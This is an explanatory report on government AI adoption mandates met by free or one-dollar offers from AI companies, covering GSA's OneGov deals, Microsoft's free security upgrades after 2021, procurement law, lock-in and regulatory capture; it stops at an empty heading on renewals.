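# Government AI mandates met with free products from AI companies

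## What it means to order AI use and let companies supply it free

In July 2025, the Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* recommended that every federal agency give frontier language models (the most capable text-generating AI systems) to staff whose work could benefit, and train them to use the tools. The plan specified no funding for this. In August, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise, its chatbot for large organisations, at $1 per agency for a year.

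Similar arrangements have appeared in schools, health services and public offices in the United States, England and Estonia. A government orders or urges a public body to use AI, or in some older cases other software, usually with little or no extra money. A company then offers the product free or under a nominal-price licence, which charges a token sum such as one dollar, and often adds training. Several of the suppliers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Governments are still deciding how strictly to regulate them, so an agency may rely every day on a company that another part of the same government has to supervise.

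### Orders without money

An unfunded mandate is a duty that one authority places on another body without providing the money to carry it out. *Unfunded Mandates Reform Act Summarized* (Bea and Beth, 2004) gave Congress much the same definition. The idea comes from American federalism. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Unfunded Mandates Reform Act* (2021), the federal government had traditionally influenced states and cities by offering them grants, which they could refuse. State and local officials complained that in the 1970s and 1980s it turned to programmes that threatened penalties, withheld federal funds or overrode state law. A Senate committee agreed that states and localities had "gotten less of the Federal carrot and more of the Federal stick".

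Congress responded with the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995, which allows unfunded mandates but requires the Congressional Budget Office to estimate what a bill would oblige states, localities, tribes or businesses to spend, and to report when the cost passes a threshold. For mandates on governments, the threshold was $99 million a year in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act* (2023). If a bill would impose unfunded costs above the threshold on states and localities, any member can raise a point of order, a procedural objection that may stop the chamber from considering it. In the House, a majority can vote to consider the bill anyway. Of the 14,381 estimates that the budget office sent to Congress between 1996 and 2020, the Congressional Research Service counted 127 that found mandates on governments above the threshold, perhaps partly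 because some drafters had learned to keep costs below it.

The Act applies only to an "enforceable duty". This excludes most conditions on federal grants, because a state can decline the grant, and duties that come with joining a voluntary programme. The Act also excludes laws on civil rights and national security. It protects only states, localities, tribes and the private sector, so it does not apply when a president tells federal departments to adopt AI. Those departments can in principle pay for the tools from their existing budgets.

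State officials opposed excluding grant conditions from the Act, for reasons that also matter for free software. Patrick Sweeney, an Ohio legislator, told a Senate hearing in 1994 that programmes like Medicaid, which provides health cover for people on low incomes, were "voluntary in theory only". Congress still excluded most grant conditions. Paul Posner, a scholar of federalism, later pointed out that Washington could add onerous conditions after states had come to depend on the money. The Congressional Research Service records both arguments. A school that takes a free licence is in a milder version of the same position. It can easily refuse at the start, but may find refusing much harder two years later.

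### Duties, instructions and pledges

The Action Plan's line on federal staff begins with the word "Mandate", but it appears in a list of recommended policy actions and applies only "to the maximum extent practicable". Using "mandate" loosely hides large differences in who has to do what.

A legal duty comes from a statute or binding rule that a court or regulator can enforce. The clearest example is an Ohio law that requires school districts to adopt a policy on AI. Even this law requires only a policy, so a district could presumably comply with one that allows very little AI use.

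An executive instruction or target binds officials because a superior issued it. Officials who ignore it answer to that superior, and outsiders generally can't sue. AI adoption in US federal agencies is an example. It rests on the Action Plan and on memorandum M-25-21, in which the president's budget office told agencies to speed up their use of AI. Microsoft's free security upgrades after 2021 also followed a presidential order on cybersecurity, and agencies removed Anthropic's products in 2026 under an instruction to stop using them. Estonia's school programme is similar, since the government made AI in schools a national policy and negotiated terms with the suppliers.

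A pledge is a public promise by a company to a government, usually with no contract and no penalty for breaking it. More than 60 organisations signed the AI education pledge that the White House announced in 2025, promising resources for young people and teachers over four years. The text lists grants, teaching materials, technology, training and expertise, joined by "and/or", so a signatory can keep the pledge by providing only mentors. Companies made a similar promise about Medicare, the US health programme for older people.

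In the remaining cases, nobody ordered anything. California entered its arrangements with AI companies by choice, a union did the same with Microsoft, and NHS bodies in England accepted software that companies offered free or for a token sum. So hardly any of the cases is an unfunded mandate by the strict test. Officials still feel pressure to adopt AI, and a free offer is very hard to turn down when they have no money budgeted for it.

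### What each side gets

These exchanges tend to follow the same order. An instruction to use AI creates demand because managers now have to show that their staff use it. A company offers its product at a price low enough to accept without a budget vote. The public body gets current models quickly, often with training included. Its staff learn the product, keep their work in it and rebuild their routines around it. When the free period ends, the two sides negotiate again.

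By the time of renewal, both the agency and the vendor know more. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, expected vendors to base renewal prices on how much agencies had used the products during the promotional period, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). He welcomed this as transparency, which it is, but it also shows the vendor how heavily the agency relies on the product.

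The company's gains are less certain, though users are the easiest to count. According to Will (2026), in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, OpenAI reported over 1 million government users by September 2026, and its next federal agreement, which also covers state, local and tribal governments, widened access to about 23 million people. The larger figure includes many people who will never use ChatGPT. Those who do will form habits, and the company can tell other customers that a government trusts it. Whether the company also gains data depends on the contract. Prompts and documents could help a developer improve its models, but a buyer can prohibit that, and GSA (2026) wrote its own terms on safeguarding government data into the new agreement.

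A company's influence over the rules is harder to trace to a free product. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that filed comments objecting when GSA revised a draft contract clause on AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*), but a firm that had given nothing away could also have filed comments. A supplier may gain additional influence through officials who use its product daily and call its engineers when it breaks, but that kind of influence leaves few records.

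### Whether to accept

An agency that has never used a chatbot will struggle to write a specification for one. Laura Stanton, acting head of GSA's buying arm, gave roughly this reason for the cheap deals, saying that agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy acquisition. GSA also puts the savings from its AI agreements at about $1.4 billion and says they give roughly 3.5 million federal employees access. The savings figure may include discounts on licences that agencies would never have bought at full price, in which case it overstates the money saved.

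Refusing free AI tools has drawbacks too. In a Thomson Reuters study cited by FedScoop, 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved. If a school with no software budget turns down a free licence, it may end up with whatever its pupils already use at home, under terms the school has not read.

The main worry about free supply is that users may find it hard to leave the supplier. A switching cost is everything a user must spend or lose to change supplier, including retraining and rebuilt workflows. Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep a user with a supplier it would otherwise leave. It can be technical, as when files will not open elsewhere, or it can come from contracts or habit. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) explains that this leads to giveaways because sellers use introductory offers to compete for the power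 that switching costs will later give them over buyers.

This need not hurt the buyer. Farrell and Klemperer hold that this kind of competition can adequately replace ordinary competition, and can even be fiercer. Suppose an agency would have to spend $2 million to switch to a rival product of equal quality. Its supplier can then charge up to $2 million more than the rival over the next contract before switching would save the agency money. The agency still comes out ahead if the free year was worth $3 million to it, but loses if the year was worth only $1 million. It can only work this out beforehand if it has some idea of the later price and the cost of switching, and that cost rises as more staff build more work around the product.

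Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the federal deals fail on this point. FedScoop reports her view that the nominal price "makes the transaction sound exciting and low risk", while the lifecycle costs, dependency and weaker bargaining position come later. She expects habit to keep agencies with a supplier more than technology will, because most people would rather stay than migrate. Nicolas Chaillan, who runs Ask Sage, complained in August 2025 that these were one-year deals "with no clear understanding of year two, three, four or five", according to Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025). His company helps organisations work with AI products and filed formal protests against the deals, so he had a commercial motive. Smaller rivals such as Ask Sage may not survive a year of competing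 with a $1 price, and agencies will want those alternatives when the deals come up for renewal.

For ChatGPT, at least, the second price was milder than that. GSA secured half-price access for 27 months with no minimum spend. The pricing is token-based, which means agencies pay for the amount of text the model reads and writes. An agency's bill now depends on how much its staff use ChatGPT, and they had no reason to limit their use during the year it cost a dollar.

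Much of this dispute is about timing. If a contract signed before anyone uses the product sets the renewal price and the agency's right to take its work elsewhere, most of Tillipman's objection no longer applies. Otherwise, the agency will negotiate those terms when leaving would be hardest.

### Capture

Free supply also raises the suspicion of regulatory capture, in which an industry shifts public rules or their enforcement away from the public interest and towards its own. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes a strict definition by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss. The shift must be consistent or repeated, and the industry must have intended it and acted to bring it about. A regulator who goes easy on a company out of conviction or by mistake does not meet it. Carpenter has since explained in ProMarket that capture ranges from weak to strong, and has suggested the statutes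 Congress passes as one guide to the public interest. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, also warn that people allege capture far more often than they prove it.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely with AI because the technology moves fast, companies know much more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Lawmakers who realize how little they know turn to the firms with expertise for advice. A government that also runs its offices on those firms' products has another reason to listen to them.

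GSA's own conduct suggests that its suppliers had not simply captured it. By March 2026, while the dollar deals were still running, it had proposed the contract clause that Palantir and the others would later oppose. Lawfare reported that the draft covered control of data and portability (the ability to move to another supplier) and would override a supplier's own terms.

Like legislatures and agencies, professional associations, school boards and technical committees write rules, often with little money and few specialists. Regulatory capture of these bodies, called capture of standards, happens when the companies that a standard binds, or organizations they fund, decide its content. It differs from open self-regulation, in which companies set their own standards and, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), reputation, contract and bilateral pressure enforce them. A company's pledge works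 this way, and everyone can see who made it. The problem arises when a school board adopts a text that suppliers wrote or paid for, and parents take it for the board's independent judgement.

### Four questions

Four questions help to show what a public body has given up in a particular deal.

1. What happens when the free period ends? The new price is part of the answer. The rest is whether users could have left, and whether any did.
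2. Who writes the rules? This covers the contract and also the guidance that teachers, doctors or officials follow when they use the product.
3. Where does the data go? It matters who can read it, whether the company may train models on it, and whether the public body can get it back.
4. What becomes of the government's freedom to regulate? A government can lose this without changing any law, if officials stop proposing measures that their supplier would dislike.

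Freedom to regulate is the hardest of these to judge. The White House told agencies to spread AI among their staff and, in the same document, to find and repeal rules that hinder it. Light regulation after a free deal may therefore reflect a policy the government held before any company gave it anything.

*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) describes a US move towards "regulation by contract", in which the government relies on the terms of its purchases to govern AI. Tillipman considers this approach profoundly inadequate. Under it, an agency's power to regulate depends largely on its power to bargain, so an agency that cannot afford to change supplier loses much of both.

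## Microsoft's free security upgrades for US agencies after 2021

In 2021 Microsoft offered US federal agencies free upgrades to their security software, along with consultants to install them. The free period ended in 2022 or 2023, depending on the agency, so enough time has passed to see what agencies did once they had to pay.

### How the offer came about

The SolarWinds attack came to light in late 2020. Russian state hackers had tampered with updates from SolarWinds, a software firm, and had also exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal documents from the National Nuclear Security Administration and other agencies. Microsoft sold its office software to the government in tiers, and many federal employees had the cheaper G3 licence. The tools that might have alerted agencies to the intrusion came only with the G5, whose retail price was nearly 60% higher.

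In February 2021, a member of Congress asked Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, whether security was a profit centre. Smith replied that everything the company did, apart from philanthropy, was "designed to generate a return". Microsoft soon offered agencies a free year of Advanced Audit, a tool for detecting and investigating attacks, but fewer agencies accepted than the company had hoped.

In May 2021, President Biden ordered agencies to strengthen their defences. Around the same time, Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, for an initiative to announce at a White House summit in August. The administration wanted Microsoft to include its advanced security tools in the licences agencies already had. A Microsoft executive later told ProPublica, the news organisation that reported most of this history in 2024, that the company would not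 consider giving the tools away permanently. Smith's team instead proposed free access for a limited time.

The summit took place on 25 August 2021, and the White House (2021) published a list of company commitments the same day. Axios' *The government-industry cyberdefense dance* (2021) pointed out that the occasion was awkward because Biden had recently assembled a team of tough regulators to take on large technology companies and was now asking many of those companies for help.

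Microsoft said it would invest $20 billion over five years in the security of its own products for all its customers. It also promised $150 million in technical services to help federal, state and local governments upgrade their protection, including $50 million to help federal agencies replace old systems with cloud infrastructure, which Microsoft sells through Azure. In addition to these services, it offered free G5 upgrades for up to a year. ProPublica put the combined value of the upgrades and consulting at hundreds of millions of dollars.

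### From free trial to paid licence

ProPublica interviewed eight former Microsoft employees who had worked on what the company called the White House Offer. Most spoke anonymously. By their account, Microsoft planned from the start for agencies to pay when they renewed.

The first step was to install the products. Under one proposal, the agency would give Microsoft's consultants desks, phones and access to its network so that they could do this and train staff. Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesperson, said customers often leave free software unused because installing it and retraining people is a nuisance. The poor response to Advanced Audit supports him. The comparison is rough, because Advanced Audit was a single tool and the G5 was a whole suite, but it suggests that the free labour mattered at least as much as the free licence.

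Microsoft's sales teams also cited the White House. In June 2022, a company representative told Veterans Affairs officials that Microsoft was offering free help "in conjunction with the White House". Customers heard that they "should not have to wait to be secure until they can procure", which would appeal to an agency under orders to improve its security.

During the trials, Wes Anderson, a vice president who oversaw teams working with the Defense Department, asked staff to forecast which customers would start paying. A former sales leader said the explicit "end game" was to get the software "installed, operational and connected" in time for renewal. Two others compared the offer to a drug dealer's free samples.

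The Defense Department had resisted the G5 for years because of its price. According to the former salespeople, every department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military branches, began paying for the G5 at renewal in 2022 and 2023. Sondhi said many civilian agencies did too.

Microsoft's salespeople also advised agencies to cancel competing security products, arguing that the G5 made them redundant. They called this the "take-out" strategy. Sondhi said that one upgrade could typically displace half a dozen or more vendors. Executives at two security companies, Trellix and Proofpoint, told ProPublica that their companies had lost federal business after the deals. Sondhi now works for Trellix, so he has a stake in the story. Former sales leaders said that agencies with a full G5 suite had less reason to seek bids for security products later. They also expected the upgrades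 to increase agencies' use of Azure, which charges by storage and computing power.

A free year could change an agency's decision. Suppose an agency pays $100 per employee for the G3 and $40 for security tools from other firms. The G5 costs $160, which is $20 more than the agency pays now, and it would also have to be installed, so the agency declines. Then Microsoft offers the G5 upgrade free for a year and installs it, and the agency drops the other tools. At renewal, going back to the G3 and the other tools would save $20 per employee, but the agency would have to install those tools again and retrain its staff. If that costs more than $20 per employee, keeping the G5 is cheaper.

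Microsoft denies that it trapped anyone. Steve Faehl, the security leader for its federal business, said the company's "sole goal" was to support an urgent request from the administration. He said agencies were free to use other vendors and nothing guaranteed they would renew. In his view, customers kept the upgrades because they worked well, and competitors "should look inward". Microsoft called Anderson's forecasts a normal part of business. John Sherman, the Defense Department's chief information officer at the time, denied any favouritism and said "we knew it worked".

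The renewals don't show whether agencies stayed because switching was expensive or because they wanted the product. After the SolarWinds hack, they might have bought better security anyway, and the G5 might have won an open competition. The Defense Department said it had tested products from several vendors, but wouldn't name them to ProPublica. The testimony is much stronger evidence of what Microsoft intended than of how many agencies would have left if switching had been cheap.

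Relying on one supplier also carries a security risk, because a flaw in its products can expose many agencies at once. In 2023 Chinese hackers exploited lapses at Microsoft to break into the email accounts of senior US officials, and a federal review board blamed avoidable errors by the company. Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Eric Schmitt, a Republican, wrote to Sherman in May 2024, objecting that the department was deepening its dependence on Microsoft instead of using several vendors. Faehl called the suggestion that using Microsoft's products put customers at greater risk "wrong".

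### What the law allows

US law restricts free help to federal agencies, mainly to protect Congress's control over spending. The Antideficiency Act prohibits agencies from spending more than Congress has appropriated. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, the Act also bars them from accepting "voluntary services", except in emergencies that threaten life or property. This ban supports the spending limit because someone who works for an agency unpaid might later demand payment, leaving the agency with a debt that Congress never approved.

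Agencies have a long-accepted way around this, set out in GAO's *Department of the Treasury--Acceptance of Voluntary Services* (2014). Four people had worked unpaid for the Treasury at various times between February 2010 and April 2011, three of them writing daily briefings on European financial markets. The Treasury argued that all four had waived payment orally, but GAO ruled that the Treasury had broken the law because an agency needs a written agreement before the work begins. The person offering the services must state in the agreement that they expect no payment and waive any future claim to it. GAO calls services on these terms "gratuitous", and the bar on voluntary services does not apply to them. An agency can also sign a no-cost contract, under which it owes nothing and the contractor expects nothing from the government.

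Microsoft said that it had gratuitous-services agreements for its consultants. Such an agreement stops a company from billing for the installation later, which is the only problem the Act addresses. The company can still sell the agency a subscription to the installed software, and the agency can pay for it with money Congress has appropriated. GAO warned agencies that accept free services to avoid conflicts of interest, "both institutional and individual, actual and perceived". That warning is more relevant to later sales, but it leaves each agency to decide whether a supplier's hope of making one counts as a conflict.

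The upgrades had a different legal basis. Faehl told ProPublica that Microsoft treated them as "a 100% discount" on existing contracts, and that contract teams on both sides had reviewed the deals.

Gift rules are another possible obstacle. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchases, prohibits employees from accepting gratuities from anyone who has or wants government business. Officials usually apply this to personal perks such as meals and sports tickets, whereas a free upgrade benefits the agency. James Nagle, a lawyer and former Army contracting official, argued that the rule could still cover Microsoft's offer. He compared it to a carmaker lending an agency a free fleet for a year in the hope of selling it the cars, which he said any contracting officer would refuse. His argument is plausible, but he knew of no earlier case that had used it.

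Federal law also generally requires open competition for government contracts. An agency that accepts a full discount on an existing contract has no new price to compare with rival bids. When the free period ends, it can evaluate other products fairly and still choose the one it has, because switching would add to the cost of any rival product. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who later criticised the dollar deals for AI, told ProPublica that the free services let the government bypass competition and locked it in for later purchases. She suggested restrictions on free IT services. An agency could also protect itself under the existing rules by comparing suppliers before installing the free product, though this would take up time that Microsoft was offering to save.

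Antitrust law applies to the company's conduct, not the agency's. Christopher Sagers, who teaches the subject at Cleveland State University, said the offer might amount to exclusionary conduct, in which a dominant company shuts out rivals instead of competing on merit. Microsoft had worried about this too. Before the summit, Smith discussed the offer by phone with Tim Wu, Biden's adviser on competition policy. Microsoft first told ProPublica that the White House had reviewed the deal for antitrust concerns and "ensure[d] everything was proper". Wu said he had approved nothing and had no power to, since that job belongs to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Microsoft then withdrew its claim and described the call as informal. Wu also said that Neuberger, who wanted the deal done, had pushed him to take the call, and that Smith had not explained what the offer would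 mean for competition.

Eve Lyon, a government procurement lawyer for four decades, thought the written agreements might get Microsoft past the "laugh test". She added that "just because something is technically legal does not make it right".

### Inquiries since 2024

The FTC opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft in late 2024. People familiar with it told ProPublica that its focuses included how Microsoft packages Office with security and cloud services, and Entra ID, the product that checks whether users may log on. One source said the agency saw the growth of Microsoft's federal business despite the hacks as a sign of the company's market power.

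The FTC's investigation of Microsoft continued after the change of president. In March 2025, Fortune reported that most of the FTC's questions to Microsoft were about software licensing and about a third were about AI. By early 2026 the agency had demanded information from at least six of Microsoft's competitors. According to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026), the agency wanted to know how Microsoft bundles AI, security and identity software into products such as Windows and Office.

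The FTC's case may not lead to a ruling on the White House Offer. Feiner (2026), in *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target*, reports some of the topics in the FTC's demands, and government contracts and cybersecurity are not among them. The FTC could also drop the case quietly. Microsoft says that it is cooperating and that its practices promote competition. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*, a Supreme Court decision has left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is. If the FTC sued Microsoft, it would therefore do so with less independence from the administration that buys Microsoft's software.

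Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has proposed going further by giving Microsoft "strategic market status", which would allow the regulator to impose rules on the company's conduct. *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in October that the regulator was concerned that Microsoft makes it too hard for customers to switch. EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) lists security software and AI features among the areas for possible further work.

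In June 2024, Microsoft made a similar offer to eligible rural hospitals, giving them a free year of the private-sector equivalent of the G5. According to Faehl, the White House had again requested the offer.

### How AI chat tools differ

In 2026 ProPublica used the Microsoft case to warn agencies about chatbots priced at a dollar or less. The comparison is fair, but a chatbot is usually much easier to replace than a security suite. Security software monitors devices and controls who can log on, so an agency that changes supplier has to run two systems at once or risk a gap in its defences. An employee may only need to open a different web page to change chatbots. An agency can also license several chatbots and compare them, and a free year of one doesn't require it to remove the others.

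This advantage shrinks as agencies build more around a particular chatbot. A chatbot that searches an agency's files or carries out steps in its casework needs permissions, connections and testing, and a replacement would need them all again. Staff are also more likely to object to losing a chatbot than to losing security software, which they rarely notice running in the background.

The bills can also be less predictable. An agency considering the G5 could multiply the licence price by its number of staff, but it can't do that with token-based pricing or Azure's charges. According to ProPublica, GSA advises agencies to cap their use of AI and check it regularly, because unmonitored bills can rise fast.

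Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, comes closest to the earlier case because Microsoft can sell it as part of the office software that agencies already use. An agency that wanted to replace it might then have to renegotiate its whole Microsoft licence, even if a rival's chatbot were better and cheaper.

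## AI for a dollar in US federal agencies

Microsoft made its security offer after a hack alarmed the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made their AI offers in August 2025, within a month of the White House urging agencies to give their staff AI tools.

### An instruction with no budget

The Action Plan called for giving frontier models to all staff whose work could benefit, which covers almost anyone who works at a desk. It set no deadline or target number, so managers could not tell when they had done enough.

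The president's Office of Management and Budget had already issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. In M-25-21, on using AI, it told agencies to remove obstacles to adoption, appoint chief AI officers and publish AI strategies, while keeping extra safeguards for systems that affect people's rights or safety. In M-25-22, on buying AI, it told them to guard against vendor lock-in, for example by insisting on portable data and clear pricing. But M-25-22 applied to solicitations issued from October 2025, and GSA had signed its first dollar deals by then.

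Neither memorandum came with funding, since only Congress can appropriate money. Bell (2025) reports in *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals* that Ask Sage put the usual price of a commercial AI platform at $20 to $35 per user per month. To comply fully at those rates, an agency with 10,000 staff would have paid between $2.4 million and $4.2 million a year to cover everyone, from a budget Congress had set before the instruction was issued.

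In *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026) sharply criticized the government for spending eight months telling agencies to adopt AI faster and "treat governance as something to sort out later". This is a little unfair to M-25-22, which calls for several of the protections she wants. Her criticism fits the dollar deals better, because agencies could sign up without any of those protections in place.

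### What the dollar bought

GSA made the deals through OneGov, a programme it had launched in April 2025 to negotiate software prices for the whole government as a single customer. GSA (2025) announced the ChatGPT offer on 6 August, two weeks after the Action Plan. Six days later Anthropic offered its chatbot, Claude, to Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch. Later that month Google undercut both by charging 47 cents per agency for Gemini for Government. Elon Musk's xAI then offered Grok for 42 cents, and the search company Perplexity offered its product for 25 cents.

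In August 2025, GSA announced a price for Claude of $1 per agency, for up to a year. Many reports instead give the price as $1 per user, including *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month* (Robles, 2026) and *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). GSA probably caused the confusion. In August 2026, its online catalogue, *OneGov IT*, still listed Claude at "$1 per User", on the same page as ChatGPT at $1 per agency.

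Mistaking the $1 charge per agency for a charge per user turns a $1 bill into a $10,000 one for an agency with 10,000 employees. Both sums are tiny compared with the commercial price, but only a charge per user, however small, requires someone to decide who needs an account.

Carahsoft, the government software distributor that handled the ChatGPT orders, offered terms that encouraged agencies to sign up everyone. Its product page, *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov*, promised that customers would "not be trued up", meaning that Carahsoft would not bill them afterwards for extra users. Carahsoft also set the same end date, 30 September 2026, for every agency, so one that joined in June 2026 got less than four months for its dollar.

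The $1 price covered only what Carahsoft called "Core" ChatGPT. Agencies got generous credits for the advanced models during the first 60 days, and Carahsoft sold more credit packs after that. It also sold training and support, including packages from the consultancies Slalom and BCG that lasted from five weeks to a year. An agency whose staff used the advanced models heavily could have faced substantial charges well before the promotion ended.

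GSA listed a free first year of Microsoft's Copilot alongside 70% off the upgrade from the G3 licence to the G5. Microsoft had given away the same upgrade after 2021.

### Access, use and the $1.4 billion

In May 2026, Birgit Smeltzer, who runs GSA's Office of IT Products, said agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products. She said this had brought "availability" to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop. By September, GSA's figure was about 3.5 million.

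The total of 3.4 million counts everyone with access, including employees who have never opened ChatGPT. Dividing it by 120 orders gives about 28,000 people per order, which suggests that whole departments signed up at once.

OpenAI's figure of 1 million is hard to interpret for the same reason. In August, a spokesperson told FedScoop that the company had over 1 million users in federal, state and local government. A month later, Will reported OpenAI as saying that over 1 million government employees had access. If the figure counts users, fewer than a third of the 3.5 million employees covered were using ChatGPT, even if all of those users were federal employees.

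Early use was probably light. In Nextgov/FCW's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies’ AI adoption, GSA official says* (2026), Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, said many of the agencies buying through OneGov may have had "early, light contact" with the technology. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) puts weekly active users of Claude for Government at about eight times the February level, and usage in federal civilian agencies at about 20 times the level of a year earlier. In between, agencies had removed Anthropic's products under instruction and begun to bring them back. Because the starting figures are unpublished, these multiples show that use was growing fast in October 2026, but not how many federal employees relied on Claude.

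GSA credits OneGov with saving about $1.68 billion, including $1.4 billion from AI. If all 120 orders had been for a dollar product, the government would have paid $120, so almost all of the $1.4 billion must be an estimate of what agencies would otherwise have spent.

GSA's announcements give the $1.4 billion total but not the price it is based on. Divided among 3.5 million employees, it comes to $400 each, or about $33 a month for a year. That is near the top of Ask Sage's range of $20 to $35 for a commercial licence. GSA may have calculated it another way, and some employees had access to several products, but the total looks very much like the cost of a full-price licence for everyone with access, whether or not they logged in.

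With no extra money for AI, most agencies would more likely have bought licenses for a few teams and asked for more the following year. If agencies would have paid for 1 million of the 3.5 million employees, they saved $400 million, at the same $400 per employee. An agency that wouldn't have bought any licenses saved no money, though it did get a useful product for a dollar.

Smeltzer argued that the official figure may be too low because some agencies had used OneGov prices as a bargaining tool in their own negotiations, which GSA's total would miss, according to Government Executive's *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (2026). The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, for example, has negotiated discounts outside the programme. Such savings are real, but they would have to be very large to make up for licences that nobody would have bought. Smeltzer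 also expected OneGov prices to "eventually increase".

### The Ask Sage protests

Ask Sage tried to stop the deals before any came up for renewal. On 15 August 2025 it filed bid protests (formal complaints about how the government awards contracts) with GAO, the congressional auditor. It objected that the deals set no prices for later years, that $1 bore no relation to commercial practice, and that some of the products lacked FedRAMP authorisation, the government's security approval for cloud services. When Google joined OneGov, Ask Sage filed a third protest on the same basic grounds (Washington Technology, *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement*, 2025).

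GAO dismissed the OpenAI and Anthropic protests in December without considering whether any of this was true. In the ChatGPT case, *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), it reasoned that GSA had amended an existing contract rather than awarded a new one. ChatGPT had been on Carahsoft's government contract since June 2024, and in August 2025 GSA changed only that contract's price list. GAO reviews the award of contracts and generally leaves later changes to the agency as "contract administration".

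There is an exception for changes so large that they amount to a new contract, which the government should have opened to competition. Ask Sage tried to use this exception, but GAO replied that only a company that had bid, or might bid, for the contract itself could do so. Ask Sage's products, like those of more than 300 other companies, reach agencies through the same Carahsoft contract, which made it a supplier to the contractor. GAO accepted that the ChatGPT deal might hurt Ask Sage's sales but held that a supplier's losses were too indirect to entitle it to challenge the change.

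Very few companies can challenge such a deal after this decision. Rival AI firms that sell through Carahsoft can't, because they are suppliers, like Ask Sage. Another reseller might qualify as a possible bidder, but it would have to show that cutting a price to $1 changed the scope of the contract, and it might be reluctant to protest if it wanted to sell the same products. Microsoft had also treated its free upgrades as a discount on existing contracts. Under GAO's reasoning, a company that already has a product on a government contract can cut the price to almost nothing with little risk of a successful protest.

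Nicolas Chaillan, Ask Sage's chief executive, blamed "exploitative loopholes" and predicted that the practice would waste billions, according to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025). His prediction is guesswork, but he has a point about the loophole.

GSA denies that OneGov limits competition or creates lock-in. It says agencies remain free to choose among products and must still follow the normal rules for comparing offers when they place an order. GSA signed up several competing AI companies within weeks, which supports the first claim. The second claim is weaker, because the long-standing rules for these contracts let an agency place a very small order, such as one for a dollar, with any contractor on the list without seeking other quotes. The rules require a proper comparison only once the price rises, and by then staff have been using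 one product for a year.

### Buying-in

Section 3.501 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) defines "buying-in" as making an offer below expected cost while planning to recover the loss later. The company may plan to raise the value of the contract after winning it, for instance through overpriced changes, or to win follow-on contracts at artificially high prices.

The dollar deals plainly meet the first half of this definition wherever an agency used the product much, because a dollar doesn't cover the computing. The second half is harder to establish. A company that gives away a year and then charges the normal market price has run a promotion, and the FAR allows it to profit afterwards. The deal is buying-in only if the company was counting on a later price that competition would not have allowed.

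Buying-in isn't illegal either. Section 3.501 requires the government's contracting officers to keep the company from recovering its losses through contract changes, or through follow-on contracts subject to cost analysis, in which officials examine the supplier's spending. That rarely helps with commercial software, because the government normally judges the price against the market and never sees the supplier's costs. The section's more useful advice is to get a price for as much of the programme as possible at the start, through a multi-year contract or priced options. A priced option would have let agencies continue in the second year at a price OpenAI had set in August 2025, before anyone depended on ChatGPT.

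Carahsoft's terms had nothing like that. According to FedScoop, Carahsoft wrote on its Gemini page that customers "must renew at a per user price" but did not give the price. For ChatGPT, it said subscriptions would not renew automatically and that prices depended on the number of users. For Claude, it gave only the end date.

Tillipman based her analysis of OneGov on section 3.501 in a March 2026 paper. She compared the promotional prices with resellers' published prices and found that the gap can be substantial, but most renewal terms are not public. She calls the deals the procurement equivalent of a loss leader, a cheap item that draws shoppers into a supermarket.

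She expects agencies to keep using the product partly out of habit and partly because they lose some of their ability to do the work any other way during the cheap year. An agency could export every file and still find that its staff had forgotten how they used to write the monthly report. By then it is also late to ask for rights such as help with moving data. FedScoop quotes her as writing, "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal."

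She proposes several remedies. The first, and the most valuable, is binding prices for the period after the promotion, which would apply the FAR's advice on early price commitments to AI subscriptions. Companies might respond by offering smaller discounts, but agencies could at least compare the full price of each offer, including the period after the promotion.

An agency could also limit its pilot by restricting who uses the product, and for what, until it has judged the results. *Buy SI*, GSA's guide to buying AI (which GSA now calls "super intelligence"), likewise recommends starting with a small group of users. But a manager has little reason to limit access when 10,000 accounts cost $1, the same as 100, and the White House wants AI to be widely available.

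Tillipman also wants agencies to record which tasks and teams have come to depend on a product. This would cost little and correct an imbalance, since the supplier already knows how much each agency uses its product. Without this record, an agency has to guess its switching cost when the contract comes up for renewal.

Finally, she would let companies join OneGov only if their full terms, including those that apply after the promotion, were made public. GSA has the power to impose this, and companies that want a million government users would probably accept. It would also help smaller competitors, who could then show that they were cheaper over three years even if they could not match the one-dollar price in the first year.

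### The renewals

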